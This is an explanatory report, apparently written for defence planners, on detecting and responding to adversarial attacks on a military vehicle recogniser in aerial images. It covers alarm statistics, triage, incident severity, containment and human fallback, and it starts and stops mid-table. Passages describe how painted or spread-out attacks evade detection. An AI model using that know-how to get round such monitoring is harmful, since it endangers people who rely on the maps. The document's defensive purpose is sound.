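| 7 | 17 | 12.0 + 17 − 11.6 | 17.4 |

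The chart gives a warning on day 7, although no single day came near 20 alarms. During the six-day delay before the warning, the opponent attacked 30 tiles.

Choosing H is a compromise. Documentation from the software company SAS describes the aim as a long average wait between warnings when nothing has changed and a short one after a real shift. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014) sets the limit by simulating normal data many times and counting the false warnings. In its example, the chance of any false warning in 56 periods had to be below 10%. The air force has 100 charts, so if each gave a false warning once every 500 days on average, there would be one about every five days.

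A CUSUM won't detect an attack that is spread thinly enough. If the opponent attacks one tile a day in each of 50 sectors, each sector has an expected 10.9 alarms, which is less than μ + K, so the charts stay close to zero. A chart of the daily total could detect these 50 attacks in about six days, but only if the total varies by just 31 alarms from day to day.

### Why snow can look like an attack

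In practice the total will vary much more. The calculations so far treat false alarms as independent, but snow, low sun or flooded fields affect thousands of tiles at once. If the first snow raises the false alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the air force gets 1,500 alarms instead of 1,000. By the simple formula, that is 16 standard deviations above normal, even though there has been no attack.

Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, showed that a scan for clusters can mislead badly when it ignores correlation between neighbouring areas. They simulated disease counts that tended to rise and fall together in neighbouring counties. A scan that should have given false alarms 1% of the time gave them up to 80% of the time. They then applied the scan to chickenpox in the regions of France over 117 four-week periods, and it found a cluster significant at the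 0.1% level in 108 of them. After they allowed for the correlation between regions, only two periods had a cluster significant even at the 5% level.

Milder correlation can also raise the false alert rate. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses census data in which the variance of the counts was only 22% higher than under the independent model. At some thresholds, this made false alerts about one and a half times as common as the model predicted.

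The air force should therefore calculate its standard deviations from past days instead of using the formula. The Farrington method, a standard tool in disease surveillance, similarly uses past counts to estimate how much more they vary than the simple model allows. If the daily total has a standard deviation of 150, an increase of 44 from an attack spread over the whole territory is only 0.3 standard deviations, which is too small to detect in the total. If the variance within a sector is four times what the formula gives, the standard deviation there is about 6.3. A sector with 54 alarms would then be seven standard deviations above normal, so a concentrated attack is still easy to see.

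It also helps to compare the day's alarm counts across sectors with similar ground and weather. Snow should raise the count in every snowy sector, while an attack on one supply road raises it in only one or two. A local rise is fairly good evidence of an attack but not proof, because a flood or a field of new greenhouses can also cause one.

An unusually low number of alarms also deserves attention. In one test in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs*, a version of the detector set up on ordinary photographs caught 86% of attacks on ordinary photographs but only 66% of attacks on medical images. The medical images generally scored lower, so the threshold was too high for them. If a sector drops from ten alarms a day to two, attacks there may have become harder to detect, so the drop alone doesn't show that the sector is safer.

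### The first few hours

Once a sector exceeds its limit, the air force needs to triage the alarms to decide whether to take them further, which should take minutes to hours. Someone first secures the day's records. Four checks follow, and the estimate of harm should start at the same time as the first check.

1. Analysts look at the tiles before they see the recogniser's answers. Stripes, a patch or a plywood truck may settle the matter in ten minutes. A faint digital change is invisible, so tiles that look normal make a physical attack less likely but say little about an intrusion.
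2. They consult a second model and another sensor. Suppose one of these contradicts the recogniser on 60% of attacked tiles but on only 3% of clean tiles with false alarms. Among the day's 1,044 alarms, that leaves 27 real and about 30 false, so the share of real ones rises from 4% to 47%. Agreement is weaker evidence of safety, because one attack can fool two models.
3. They look for recent changes in the software, the threshold, the camera, the aircraft's height and the weather. If alarms rose in every sector an hour after an update, the update is the likely cause. It would be a poor explanation for a rise in a single sector. Proving the cause takes longer and can wait.
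4. An operations officer estimates the possible harm. The officer finds out who will use the results from this sector in the next day, for what, and whether they could reverse the decision.

Ho and colleagues suggest a useful measure for the last step, which they call the decision margin:

m = t_decision − t_intervention

The warning margin is the time between the end of triage and the action that a warning could prevent. The measure was developed for fraudulent video calls, where a warning is useless once the victim has sent the money. If a commander will approve a strike at 14:00 and triage ends at 13:30, the margin is half an hour. If triage ends at 14:05, the margin is negative and the warning comes too late. When time is short, the officer handling triage should tell the commander that the classifier's labels are in doubt before triage is complete.

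Analysts should also record why each false alarm happened. Erbacher argues that researchers should study false alarms as closely as they study real attacks. If greenhouses caused 300 of the 999 false alarms, the developers may be able to remove almost a third of the workload with one change.

### How often is there an attacker?

Public records suggest that most AI failures are accidents. In a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% involved no attacker. Brennen (2026) summarises the analysis in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies.

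An air force shouldn't simply adopt that figure. An incident gets into the news only if somebody notices it, and a successful attempt to hide a truck may go unnoticed. Armed forces also keep many of their failures secret. Most importantly, few people had a reason to attack the systems of that period, while an enemy army has an obvious one.

War should make accidents more common as well as attacks, because units use systems in new places, with damaged equipment and hurried updates. The share of wartime incidents that involve an attacker is therefore uncertain. The public figures correspond to one attack for every 19 accidents. By a rough calculation, if war made attacks 20 times as common relative to accidents, about half of incidents would involve an attacker. If it made them five times as common, about a fifth would. Nobody has published the data needed to choose between these estimates.

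The finding is still a good reason not to assume an attack whenever something goes wrong. Operators who do may overlook a faulty update and blame an enemy for it. But the finding doesn't justify ignoring a cluster of alarms in one sector, which is much more specific evidence than a general average.

### Written triggers

The air force should decide in advance what will make it act, because people under pressure tend to wait for one more piece of evidence. Official guidance is still incomplete. NIST plans one set of recommendations for attacks on AI and another, focused on harm, for misuse and malfunction. At first, the air force won't know which applies. According to the security company RockCyber, the US federal playbook covers confirmed malicious activity where a major incident has been declared or "not yet been reasonably ruled out". The second condition is sensible because it makes doubt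 a reason to continue. But somebody must still confirm malicious activity before the playbook applies, and for a recogniser that might take weeks.

Brennen's definition of an AI incident fits the air force's situation better. It covers unexpected behaviour that causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property", whether or not anyone intended it. The triggers below follow the same idea, and meeting the trigger in either column is enough to declare an incident. The numbers suit the invented air force and would need adjusting elsewhere.

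| Step | Evidence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring and triage | 20 or more alarms in a sector; a CUSUM above 16; one unexplained miss reported by another source | Commanders will rely on a sector with new weather, new terrain or newly updated software |
| Open an incident | 25 or more alarms in a sector and no ordinary explanation after triage; two tiles with visible signs of an attack; 15 or fewer of the 20 test trucks found | Doubtful labels support a strike or a troop movement in the next 24 hours |
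| Propose a major incident | Unexplained differences between raw images and those the recogniser received; unexplained failures in several sectors or units | Wrong labels could plausibly get people killed, and no other source can check them in time |

The harm column matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose triage leaves a 10% chance that the recogniser is failing to detect vehicles in one sector, and a convoy of 30 trucks is due to drive through it because the map shows an empty road. Delaying the convoy for two hours while a drone checks the road does little harm compared with an ambush. It would make no sense to wait for proof of an attack, because the convoy is in the same danger if snow is causing the recogniser to fail.

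Several triggers are designed to work without any alarm from the attack detector, because the detector may well miss striped paint. If soldiers report six trucks on a road where the recogniser found none, that should start triage even if the sector had a normal count of ten alarms.

Triggers based on possible harm will sometimes raise false alarms, and an opponent could try to set them off so that the air force stops trusting a working system. A trigger that proposes a major incident should therefore only require a senior officer to decide, within a fixed time, whether to declare one. The air force can also test the triggers on its records from the last 90 days. If they would have proposed a major incident every week, they are too sensitive, and officers will soon ignore them, like the guards in Axelsson's burglar alarm example.

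## Declaring and running a major incident

Declaring a major incident puts one person in charge, with authority to interrupt everyone else's work, including that of a commander waiting for images. The senior officer who decides whether to declare one needs criteria, but most organisations wrote theirs for computers that stop working or lose data, and an image classifier under attack may do neither.

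### What makes an incident major

ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. Under ITIL, an incident is major if it significantly affects the business and needs an immediate, coordinated response. JESIP, which sets common working principles for the UK's police, fire and ambulance services, defines a major incident as an event with "a range of serious consequences" for which one or more services have to make special arrangements. Such an event goes beyond normal business and is likely to involve serious harm, damage, disruption or a risk to life.

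The emergency services' definition suits the air force better. If a map shows an empty road and there are 50 enemy trucks on it, the consequences can be serious even though every computer is running.

The UK's National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC, 2023) says that the people who may reach the scene first need to be able to declare a major incident and to understand the benefits of doing so early. In the air force, that person is probably a night-shift supervisor. If the senior officer hasn't decided within 15 minutes, the supervisor should be able to declare the incident alone. An unnecessary declaration wastes a few hours of work, which is usually much less harmful than declaring late.

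Governments also rank cyber incidents by severity. The US government's 2016 schema has levels from 0 to 5, and the UK's NCSC has six categories, with category 1 the most serious. The US military's 2012 manual, *Cyber Incident Handling Program*, has ten categories.

| Scale | What determines the rank | How 50 hidden trucks might rank |
|---|---|---|
| US severity schema | Likely harm to national security, public safety, the economy and similar interests | Possibly level 3 or higher, which makes an incident "significant", if anyone counts paint as a cyber incident |
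| NCSC categories | Who suffers and how badly, from one person up to the whole country | Unclear, because the scale mainly describes civilian victims |
| US military manual | Mainly what somebody did to a computer or network | An intrusion if somebody altered the image files; no obvious category for paint |

The military manual fits this kind of attack worst, because a soldier who paints stripes on a truck does nothing to a computer. Staff could file the alarms under the manual's category for events still under investigation, but once they had found the paint, they would have no suitable category to move the case to.

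### When a working system gives wrong answers

On the day of the attack, the recogniser labels all 50,000 tiles on time. No server fails and nobody steals any data, so outage monitoring detects nothing unusual. Accuracy figures may not reveal much either. Suppose the recogniser normally misses 50 of 1,000 trucks, and the attack hides another 50 trucks on top of those 1,000. Its miss rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, which would still meet a contract that required it to find 90% of trucks.

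The harm from an attack depends on what people are about to do with the classifier's results, so the air force should base severity on the decisions affected. Staff can start from their triage estimate of harm and check whether another source could confirm each result in time.

Suppose staff find 40 planned actions that use the map of the attacked sector. A patrol or a drone has confirmed the situation for 31 of them. Of the other nine, seven are easy to reverse, such as the choice of a site for a fuel store. The last two, a convoy of 30 trucks and an artillery strike, are hard to reverse, so the incident is major. An attack on 5,000 tiles of marsh that nobody plans to enter might not be major, even though it would affect 100 times as many tiles.

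| Severity | Decisions affected | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | None that relies on the doubtful results alone | Shift supervisor |
| Serious | Some rely on them alone, but commanders can check or reverse them in time | Head of the analysis unit |
| Major | Some could get people killed and nobody can check them in time, or commanders have already carried them out | A named incident leader with authority over all the teams |

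These criteria have two weaknesses. An intruder who practises on tiles of marsh could later alter more important ones, so evidence of an intrusion should raise the severity by a level. The air force also may not know who uses its results, in which case it should assume the higher level until it finds out.

### Who may take the system out of use

The UK has an unusually clear rule on withdrawing faulty systems. Under the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), a system found to be behaving outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement. The directive covers software that detects and recognises objects in surveillance images. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest public version, but the ministry intends to review the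 directive at least every two years, so a new one may follow soon.

The rule does not specify who has to withdraw the system, or how sure that person has to be. It also does not define "acceptable bounds". The directive requires clear performance targets, which could serve as bounds, but the attack in the example would not push the system below a target of 90%. The air force needs narrower bounds, such as a minimum detection rate for each sector.

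The ministry also wants staff to halt a system "in a safe manner". If the air force switched the recogniser off without warning, its analysts would face 50,000 unread tiles, which could also endanger people. Where an opponent may push a system outside its operating envelope, the directive requires developers to consider whether it should "fail safe" (stop in a harmless state) or "fail operational" (keep working in a reduced way).

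The directive's approval levels suggest who would carry out the review. The most serious ethical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top officials, or exceptionally to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees, and moderate and minor ones stay with the individual command, such as the Royal Air Force. But these levels were designed for approving projects, and a committee is unlikely to be able to respond quickly to an incident overnight. A sensible arrangement would let anyone in charge of a shift withdraw the system, but allow only the higher level to restore it.

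Each British command also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who should hear about a major incident on the same day but shouldn't lead the response. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers, describes their role as strategic. They make sure that their command has rules, training and ways to escalate problems. They aren't responsible for technical work, the assurance of individual systems or operational deployment. The senior responsible owners of individual projects escalate the more significant risks, and the rest stay at local level. The ministry also says it has had good early experience with more junior responsible AI officers, who can report AI incidents from their units.

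The report also identifies a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest challenge across all the commands, so an air force can't assume that somebody who understands the model will be on call.

Civilian guidance is more specific about who does what. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, includes a sample table of roles that distinguishes the person accountable for a task from the person who does it.

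| Task | Accountable | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Investigate the technical cause | AI engineer | AI engineer |
| Take the model offline | Incident commander | AI engineer |
| Communicate with outsiders | Legal and compliance staff | Communications staff |
| Write the report afterwards | Incident commander | AI engineer |

The incident commander leads the response. The table has no column for the people who use the system. A company whose chatbot fails may manage without that column, but an air force that did so would leave out the military commander whose troops are already on the road.

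In the United States, the power to switch a system off may be missing from the start. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applies the Pentagon's software acquisition rules to a hypothetical targeting system and finds no dedicated document for human oversight in the core guidance. It also finds no fixed check, before the programme enters its execution phase, that people will be able to oversee the system. Nobody has to prove at that point that the off switch works, although programme managers must still follow the Pentagon's general policy on responsible AI.

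Pressure to field systems quickly could weaken such checks further. In June 2026 the UK set up a taskforce to give its forces AI tools faster, including some that process intelligence data. According to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the taskforce has exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. The announcement does not list these controls, so it is unclear whether JSP 936 is among them.

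### What the written procedures cover

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework divides the response into five phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment; eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. It also summarises NIST's 2025 guidance on incident response, SP 800-61 Revision 3, which replaced an older step-by-step cycle with six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For an AI system, governing includes deciding in advance who may put new model weights (the network's learned numbers) into service.

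Neither document would help much during an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI wrote its framework mainly for language models and the agents built on them. Its list of incident types includes a strip of tape on a speed limit sign that makes a car misread the limit, but none of its six sample playbooks covers this kind of attack on images. Four deal with manipulated prompts, memories or documents in language-model systems, and one with stolen cloud credentials. The sixth is for detecting poisoned training data, which could matter for an image classifier, but it ends once a person has confirmed the poisoning and has no steps for containing it.

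Other official texts cover other parts of the problem:

- The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It asks developers and operators to prepare incident and recovery plans, keep logs that an investigator can use, and support affected users.
- The *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, is about how companies and governments can voluntarily share information on AI incidents.
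- The US military's manual from 2012 sets out steps from detection to a final review, along with deadlines for reporting. It predates the modern research on attacks against neural networks.

Armed forces may have better procedures that they keep secret, and outsiders can't tell whether any force has a tested procedure for a misled image classifier. In the public version of JSP 936, the words "extant internal policy" replace references to internal documents, and the ministry has not released the second part, which was to describe the senior officers' role in more detail. In Australia, an article on The Cove, an army website, offers five draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from 2026, ranks developing response playbooks for AI third for cost-effectiveness, which suggests that much of this work remains.

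An air force that has to write its own procedure can start from two recommendations by Brennen. Every AI system should have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and staff need to know what to do with the system in the meantime. The organisation also needs a response policy that covers nine topics:

1. who takes part in the response
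2. who makes decisions during an incident
3. how to triage incidents
4. how to reproduce and verify them
5. when to watch an attacker and when to stop him
6. how to document custody of affected systems and data
7. how to communicate during and after an incident
8. who is accountable for the response
9. who revises the policy over time

An air force should also review decisions that people have already made using the system's results, and it should rehearse its response to incidents. In-Q-Tel runs hour-long role-plays about failures of fictional AI systems, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends such an exercise every quarter. During a rehearsal, staff might discover, for example, that the only person with the password to stop the model is on leave.

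### The first hour

Suppose that at 06:00 a patrol reports six trucks on a supply road where the recogniser found none. The sector has 54 alarms instead of the usual ten. The weather is clear and nobody has updated the software. The trucks look ordinary on the screen, so analysts cannot rule out tampering with the image data. A friendly convoy is due to use the road at 11:00.

1. By 06:10 the supervisor has declared a major incident, named a leader and started a log. The leader doesn't examine images or repair software, since somebody busy with details can't run the response. Each decision goes into the log with its time and the reason for it.
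2. By 06:20 the leader has warned everyone who receives results for the sector. The message could read: "Sector 41, all images since 05:00 yesterday. 'No vehicles found' does not mean the road is empty. Confirm by another source before moving or firing. Next update at 08:00."
3. By 06:40 the security team has copied the evidence.
4. By 07:00 the leader has decided how far to restrict the recogniser, using the options in the containment plan.

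The warning comes first because it protects people and changes nothing on the system. It has to say that the recogniser may have missed objects, since users might otherwise distrust only the trucks it reported. If an intruder may be reading the network, the leader should send the warning by telephone or another separate channel.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying evidence, including the model's weights, before containment, because restarting or changing a system can destroy traces. The security team should also preserve the settings, the access logs and the contents of the servers' working memory, which disappear when a server restarts. A day's tiles, copied both as the aircraft recorded them and as the recogniser received them, total about 75 gigabytes, which takes ten minutes to transfer at one gigabit a second.

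For each file, the team records a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. It also notes who has held each copy and when. Investigators may later need this chain of custody to show whether an enemy caused a wrong strike. If copying the files would delay action that protects lives, the leader should take that action first and record what evidence it may have destroyed.

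### When the security team, the engineers and the commander disagree

By 07:00 the leader is likely to hear three incompatible requests. The security team wants to disconnect the servers immediately and leave them untouched. The engineers want to lower the recogniser's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, which might reveal some of the missing trucks. The commander needs a map of the route by 10:00 and doesn't want to lose the other 99 sectors.

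Each request is reasonable but could cause harm. Disconnecting the servers would stop an intruder who works through them, but it would also leave images of the whole territory unread. A lower threshold would produce more false detections and make the day's results hard to compare with earlier ones, and it wouldn't help if somebody has removed the trucks from the image files. Carrying on as before might send the convoy into an ambush.

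The leader can meet most of these needs by separating the work. The engineers test the lower threshold on copies. The security team investigates the copies and restricts access to the live servers. Two analysts read the raw images of the 250 tiles that show the road, which takes about 20 minutes. The recogniser keeps running in the other sectors, with a warning attached to its results. This plan would change if the team found signs of an intruder with wider access.

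JESIP's rule that no emergency service should put its own priorities ahead of necessary cooperation also applies here. But teams that cooperate still need to know who makes each final decision. The incident leader should decide whether the recogniser stays in use, and the commander should decide whether the convoy goes. If the same person decided both, the need for the convoy could easily influence the judgement about the recogniser.

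A commander may still insist on using the recogniser in the doubtful sector. This is sometimes right, because poor information can be better than none. If the attack only hides trucks, for example, a report of a truck is still useful, so the leader could allow the recogniser as an extra source of sightings but not as proof that a road is clear. Any exception should be in writing, cover a stated purpose and expire after, say, 12 hours. JSP 936 acknowledges that forces may have to trade ethical risks against operational needs, and it requires Responsible AI Senior Officers to ensure that somebody identifies and manages the resulting risks, but it doesn't clearly allow a commander to ignore the rule on withdrawal.

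### The first day: decisions already made

A separate team should look for earlier decisions that relied on wrong results while others deal with today's images. It first has to estimate when the attack began. The daily spot checks can take about nine days to reveal an attack of this size, so the team should go back at least that far unless other records show that the recogniser was working properly more recently.

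For the attacked sector, this means 4,500 tiles, or 12.5 hours of work. Rereading the whole territory would take 1,250 hours. Outside the sector, the team should start from decisions and check only the tiles behind them. It can take these in order of urgency:

- Planned actions, which commanders can still stop.
- Decisions still in effect, such as the position of a field hospital or an entry on a target list.
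- Completed strikes and movements, where the team has to find out whether anyone came to harm.

JSP 936 requires staff to label documents, images and other products that they made with the help of AI. This makes it easier to find reports that contain the recogniser's results. But if the recogniser missed a hidden truck, there is no report of it. If a planner saw an empty road on the map and sent a convoy down it, there may be no document that mentions the recogniser. The team therefore has to search for reports and also ask units what they did in the area.

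Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, describe a US strike on a school during the war in Iran. The strike allegedly relied on outdated data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. Cole and Wilkinson do not suggest that an opponent manipulated the system, but a wrong entry on a target list is equally dangerous whether it comes from a decoy or from old data, and it can stay there long after analysts have corrected the image. Before it strikes again, the air force should recheck every target it added during the doubtful period, and it should bring in legal advisers if it may already have hit the wrong people.

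The leader also has to tell allies and suppliers about the incident on the first day. An ally that uses the same model may have the same problem without knowing it. Shared training data can also spread a weakness. Cole and Wilkinson report that the UK agreed in August 2026 to train military AI systems on Ukrainian battlefield data, so either side would want to know quickly if that data was poisoned. The first message can be short, with the symptoms, the model version and the time of the first known error. Details of how the air force noticed the problem can wait, since they would help an opponent who intercepted the message.

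The supplier may be the only one able to retrain the model or restore an older version. *AI Security Priorities* assigns such tasks to providers, while the organisation using the system disables the affected applications and coordinates with the providers. The air force should make sure its contract covers this help, including at night and during a war. The attack may also have come through the supplier. Until the security team has ruled this out, the supplier's staff should work on copies and have no access to the live system.

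### Whether to let the opponent know

An opponent who discovers that the air force has noticed his attack will probably change it. If he has broken into the network, he may also delete his traces or return by another route. Watching him for another day or two could show how he got in and what else he can reach, but it would also give him time to do more damage.

Watching the intruder is justified only if the air force can prevent most of the harm. For example, if the intruder alters tiles after they reach the ground station and the air force has a safe copy of the raw images, software can compare the two versions and give analysts the originals of any tiles that differ. The altered tiles still go through the recogniser, so the intruder sees nothing unusual, while commanders receive the corrected results through another channel.

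The leader should decide, with the commander's agreement, whether to observe the intruder before blocking him, because a security team may value what it can learn from him more highly than the people who bear the risk do. The leader should also set a time limit for this, perhaps 48 hours, and block the intruder at once if he touches another sector, the threshold or the raw images. If there is no safe copy, it is better to block him immediately, even though the investigation will take longer.

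An air force can't stop an opponent from painting his own trucks, but it can hide the fact that the paint no longer works. If it strikes 20 painted trucks in one morning, their crews will probably try another pattern. If it has analysts find the trucks and strikes fewer of them, the opponent may keep using a pattern that people can easily recognise. However, some trucks that the air force could have stopped will then get through. The secret also becomes harder to keep as the air force warns more users.

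Secrecy does not justify withholding a warning from people in danger. A convoy, for example, can wait or take another road, and an extra reconnaissance flight beforehand gives the opponent a different explanation for the change of plan.

### The first week

Finding the cause may take longer than a week, and nobody can lead a response around the clock for that long. The air force needs at least three trained leaders who work in shifts and hand over in writing. Once a day, the leader on duty meets the security team, the engineers and the commander's staff to decide which restrictions to keep. Each restriction should have an expiry date so that somebody has to decide again whether it is needed.

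Users need an update every day, even if nothing has changed. If they hear nothing for three days, some will assume the problem is over and start trusting their maps again when they show empty roads.

The major incident can end before anyone knows the cause, once important decisions no longer depend on the doubtful results. In the example, this might happen on the fourth day, when analysts are reading all 500 of the sector's tiles every day, a drone is checking the main roads, and the team has finished reviewing earlier decisions. The unit can keep up this pace of reading for weeks. The recogniser still stays out of use in that sector until the responsible level has reviewed it.

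The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review meeting within one to two weeks of the end of an incident to find weaknesses rather than people to blame. The leader should set the date during the response, because the people who know what happened will soon return to their normal jobs or move to another posting. Nobody should delete evidence before the meeting, even if the automatic clean-up of old files is due.

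## Limiting use and falling back on people and other sensors

An air force can reduce the harm from a misled recogniser without changing the model, by changing how people use its results. For example, a convoy that waits for a drone to check the road is safer whether paint, snow or an intruder caused the recogniser to miss the trucks. These measures can therefore start before anyone knows the cause. They range from a warning that takes ten minutes to a complete shutdown, and the stricter ones create far more work.

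### The short-term containment plan

These measures belong in the short-term containment plan that Brennen recommends writing before deployment, to cover the weeks it can take to find a cause. The invented air force's plan could list them from mildest to strictest, with who may order each one, how to carry it out and what work it will create.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Extra work each day |
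|---|---|---|
| Warn users | 10 minutes | Almost none |
| Send doubtful tiles to a person | 1 hour, if engineers have prepared the setting | 1,500 tiles, or 12.5 hours |
| Require a second source before certain actions | Immediate | 9 checks by drone or patrol |
| Bar use in one sector | 1 hour | 500 tiles, or about 4 hours |
| Withdraw the recogniser | 1 hour | 50,000 tiles, or 417 hours |

These figures are based on 30 seconds per tile. Ten seconds may be enough for a spot check, but an analyst replacing the recogniser has to find, count and mark every vehicle.

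The times in the table are guesses until staff rehearse them. In its directive JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to assess how an AI system affects people in every mode of operation, which can reasonably be read to include the restricted modes in a containment plan. Without that assessment, tired staff on a night shift may be the first to discover the effects of those modes, during live operations.

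### Warnings and doubtful images

A warning can limit any kind of failure if the user has another source of information. For AI that advises an operator, the Ministry of Defence recommends identifying alternative sources of information and where they come from. With such a list, a warning that a commander's map may be wrong can also identify the drone or patrol that covers the road.

Warnings take little effort to send, so staff may send too many. If 30 of the 100 sectors have a warning for a month, users will probably start to ignore them all. The warning should also appear on the map, since a planner who starts at noon may not have seen the morning's message.

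The next measure is abstention, in which the system gives no answer on a doubtful image and passes it to a person. This takes two thresholds instead of one:

- With a score of 0.80 or more, the system reports a truck.
- With a score from 0.20 up to 0.80, it reports "doubtful" and sends the tile to an analyst.
- With a score below 0.20, it reports no truck.

Abstention helps when an attack or bad weather leaves the score in the middle of the range. In the earlier calculation from Woo and Lee's outdoor trial, a roof patch lowered a truck's score from 0.95 to between 0.20 and 0.71, so analysts would see almost all such trucks. Abstention does not help against an attack that pushes the score to 0.02, or against a decoy that scores 0.95. It also requires a recogniser that keeps low-scoring boxes, which many object detectors discard.

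If 1,500 tiles a day are doubtful, reading them takes 12.5 hours, which two analysts can manage. The first snow might raise that to 12,000 tiles and 100 hours, which is more than ten analysts can do in a day. An opponent could cause the same overload by making many harmless objects look odd. The plan should specify which doubtful tiles to read first when there are too many, and the unread ones should stay marked as doubtful instead of reverting to "no truck".

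### Why a higher threshold can make things worse

People often respond to an unreliable recogniser by accepting only its most confident answers. The table shows the possible effect on a day with 1,000 ordinary trucks and 50 painted ones, each on its own tile. The numbers are invented, but raising the confidence threshold can only reduce the number of trucks any recogniser finds.

| Threshold | Ordinary trucks found | Painted trucks found | False identifications |
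|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 980 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 0.50 | 950 | 0 | 1,050 |
| 0.80 | 850 | 0 | 300 |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 removes 750 false identifications, but it also makes the classifier miss another 100 ordinary trucks, twice as many as the opponent hid with paint. A higher threshold is therefore the wrong response to an attack that conceals vehicles. It is more useful against snow-covered sheds and crude decoys, though a good decoy may score as high as a real truck and pass either threshold.

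The right threshold depends on the decision. Suppose the score s is a fair estimate of the probability that a truck is present, a missed truck does harm M and a false report does harm F. Reporting a truck is better when the expected harm of staying silent is greater than the expected harm of a false report:

sM > (1 − s)F, or s > F / (F + M)

For a convoy choosing a road, a missed truck might be nine times as bad as a false report, so the threshold should be 0.10. For a strike, a false identification might be nine times as bad as a miss, so the threshold should be 0.90. A tile that scores 0.62 is then high enough for the convoy to check the road, but far too low to justify a strike. The air force can apply both thresholds to the same stored scores.

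This formula assumes that a tile's score reflects the probability of a truck, and an attack makes that assumption false. The two thresholds are still better than a single one, but for decisions that could kill people, the air force also needs evidence from outside the recogniser.

### A second source before anyone acts

In the earlier example, nine planned actions relied on the recogniser alone, so requiring a second source for each means nine checks. If each check takes a drone 45 minutes, one drone would need nearly seven hours to do them all, and three drones working at the same time would need two and a quarter hours. The delay might let a target escape, and the flights put the drones at risk.

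The Ministry of Defence recommends extra expert checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions, but does not require them. If an air force requires these checks, two details determine whether the requirement works during an attack.

A rule requiring confirmation of the classifier's output must cover "nothing found" as well as "truck found". Staff naturally ask for confirmation of a reported target before a strike, which catches decoys but not trucks the classifier missed. The rule should therefore be based on the planned action, so that, for example, somebody confirms that the road is clear before a convoy moves.

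A second source also needs to be independent of the recogniser. If an intelligence summary mentions eleven trucks by the wood, its writer may have taken the number from the recogniser, so it helps to record where each source gets its information. A thermal camera or radar is a better check, though some attacks can fool more than one sensor.

A person who has already seen the machine's answer can also be a poor second source. *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, by Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily, among the risks of military AI. It warns that such problems can lead to misidentified targets. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, also tells US forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of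 a Bloomberg report.

Neither warning includes an estimate of the effect's size, but it could easily cancel much of the benefit of a check. Suppose the recogniser labels 20 decoys as trucks, and an analyst who hasn't seen the labels would reject 14 of them. If seeing the labels leads him to accept half of those 14, he rejects only seven, and the other 13 pass, each apparently confirmed by both the recogniser and the analyst. The air force can measure this effect with known decoys by showing the labels to half of its analysts and hiding them from the rest.

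### Barring some uses

When a warning and a second source aren't enough, the air force can narrow the operating envelope, meaning the places, conditions, targets and uses for which the system is approved. The Ministry of Defence requires measures that constrain an AI system's behaviour and suggests limits by place, time or function. In the example, the air force might rule out using the system in sector 41, at dusk, or to select targets for a strike.

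The best restriction covers the sectors or target types where the errors occur, even if nobody can explain them. If the missed trucks are all in one sector, banning the classifier there adds about four hours of image reading a day, and it can still be used in the other 99 sectors. If the missed trucks are spread across six sectors but are all fuel trucks, a ban by target type makes more sense. A ban by sector will fail as soon as the opponent drives painted trucks into another sector, and a ban by target type will fail against an intruder who alters other targets too.

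When only a few errors are known, the boundary of the restricted area is mostly guesswork. Five missed trucks may all be in one sector only because a patrol happened to be there to see them. It is safer to start by banning the most dangerous uses, such as declaring a road clear, across the whole territory, and banning other uses in a smaller area. Spot checks outside that area then show whether to move its boundary.

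A ban can also fail because people keep using what they can see. If the labels for sector 41 stay on the map, a planner in a hurry will look at them. The software should remove them and mark the area "not assessed", since an area without labels looks like an empty one.

### What ten analysts can read

Most of these measures send tiles to people, and few people are available. At 30 seconds a tile, ten analysts on eight-hour shifts can read 9,600 tiles a day, about 19% of the day's 50,000, and fewer if they take proper breaks. Reading all 50,000 would take about 417 hours, or 52 analysts.

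Chochtoulas and colleagues recommend human oversight as a safeguard but also argue that modern operations are too fast and too large for manual work alone. Both points are right, and together they mean that the air force has to choose what its analysts read. A rough measure of the value of reading a tile is

V = p × r × L

where p is the chance that the recogniser's answer is wrong, r the chance that the analyst notices, and L the harm that a correction would prevent. Take again the 2,000 tiles that cover the roads in use tomorrow, with 20 of the 50 attacked tiles among them, and suppose that an error there does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere. A road tile has a 1 in 100 chance of hiding an attack, compared with 1 in 1,600 for the others. Reading it is worth about 160 times as much.

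The analysts could divide their 9,600 readings like this:

| Tiles | Readings |
|---|---|
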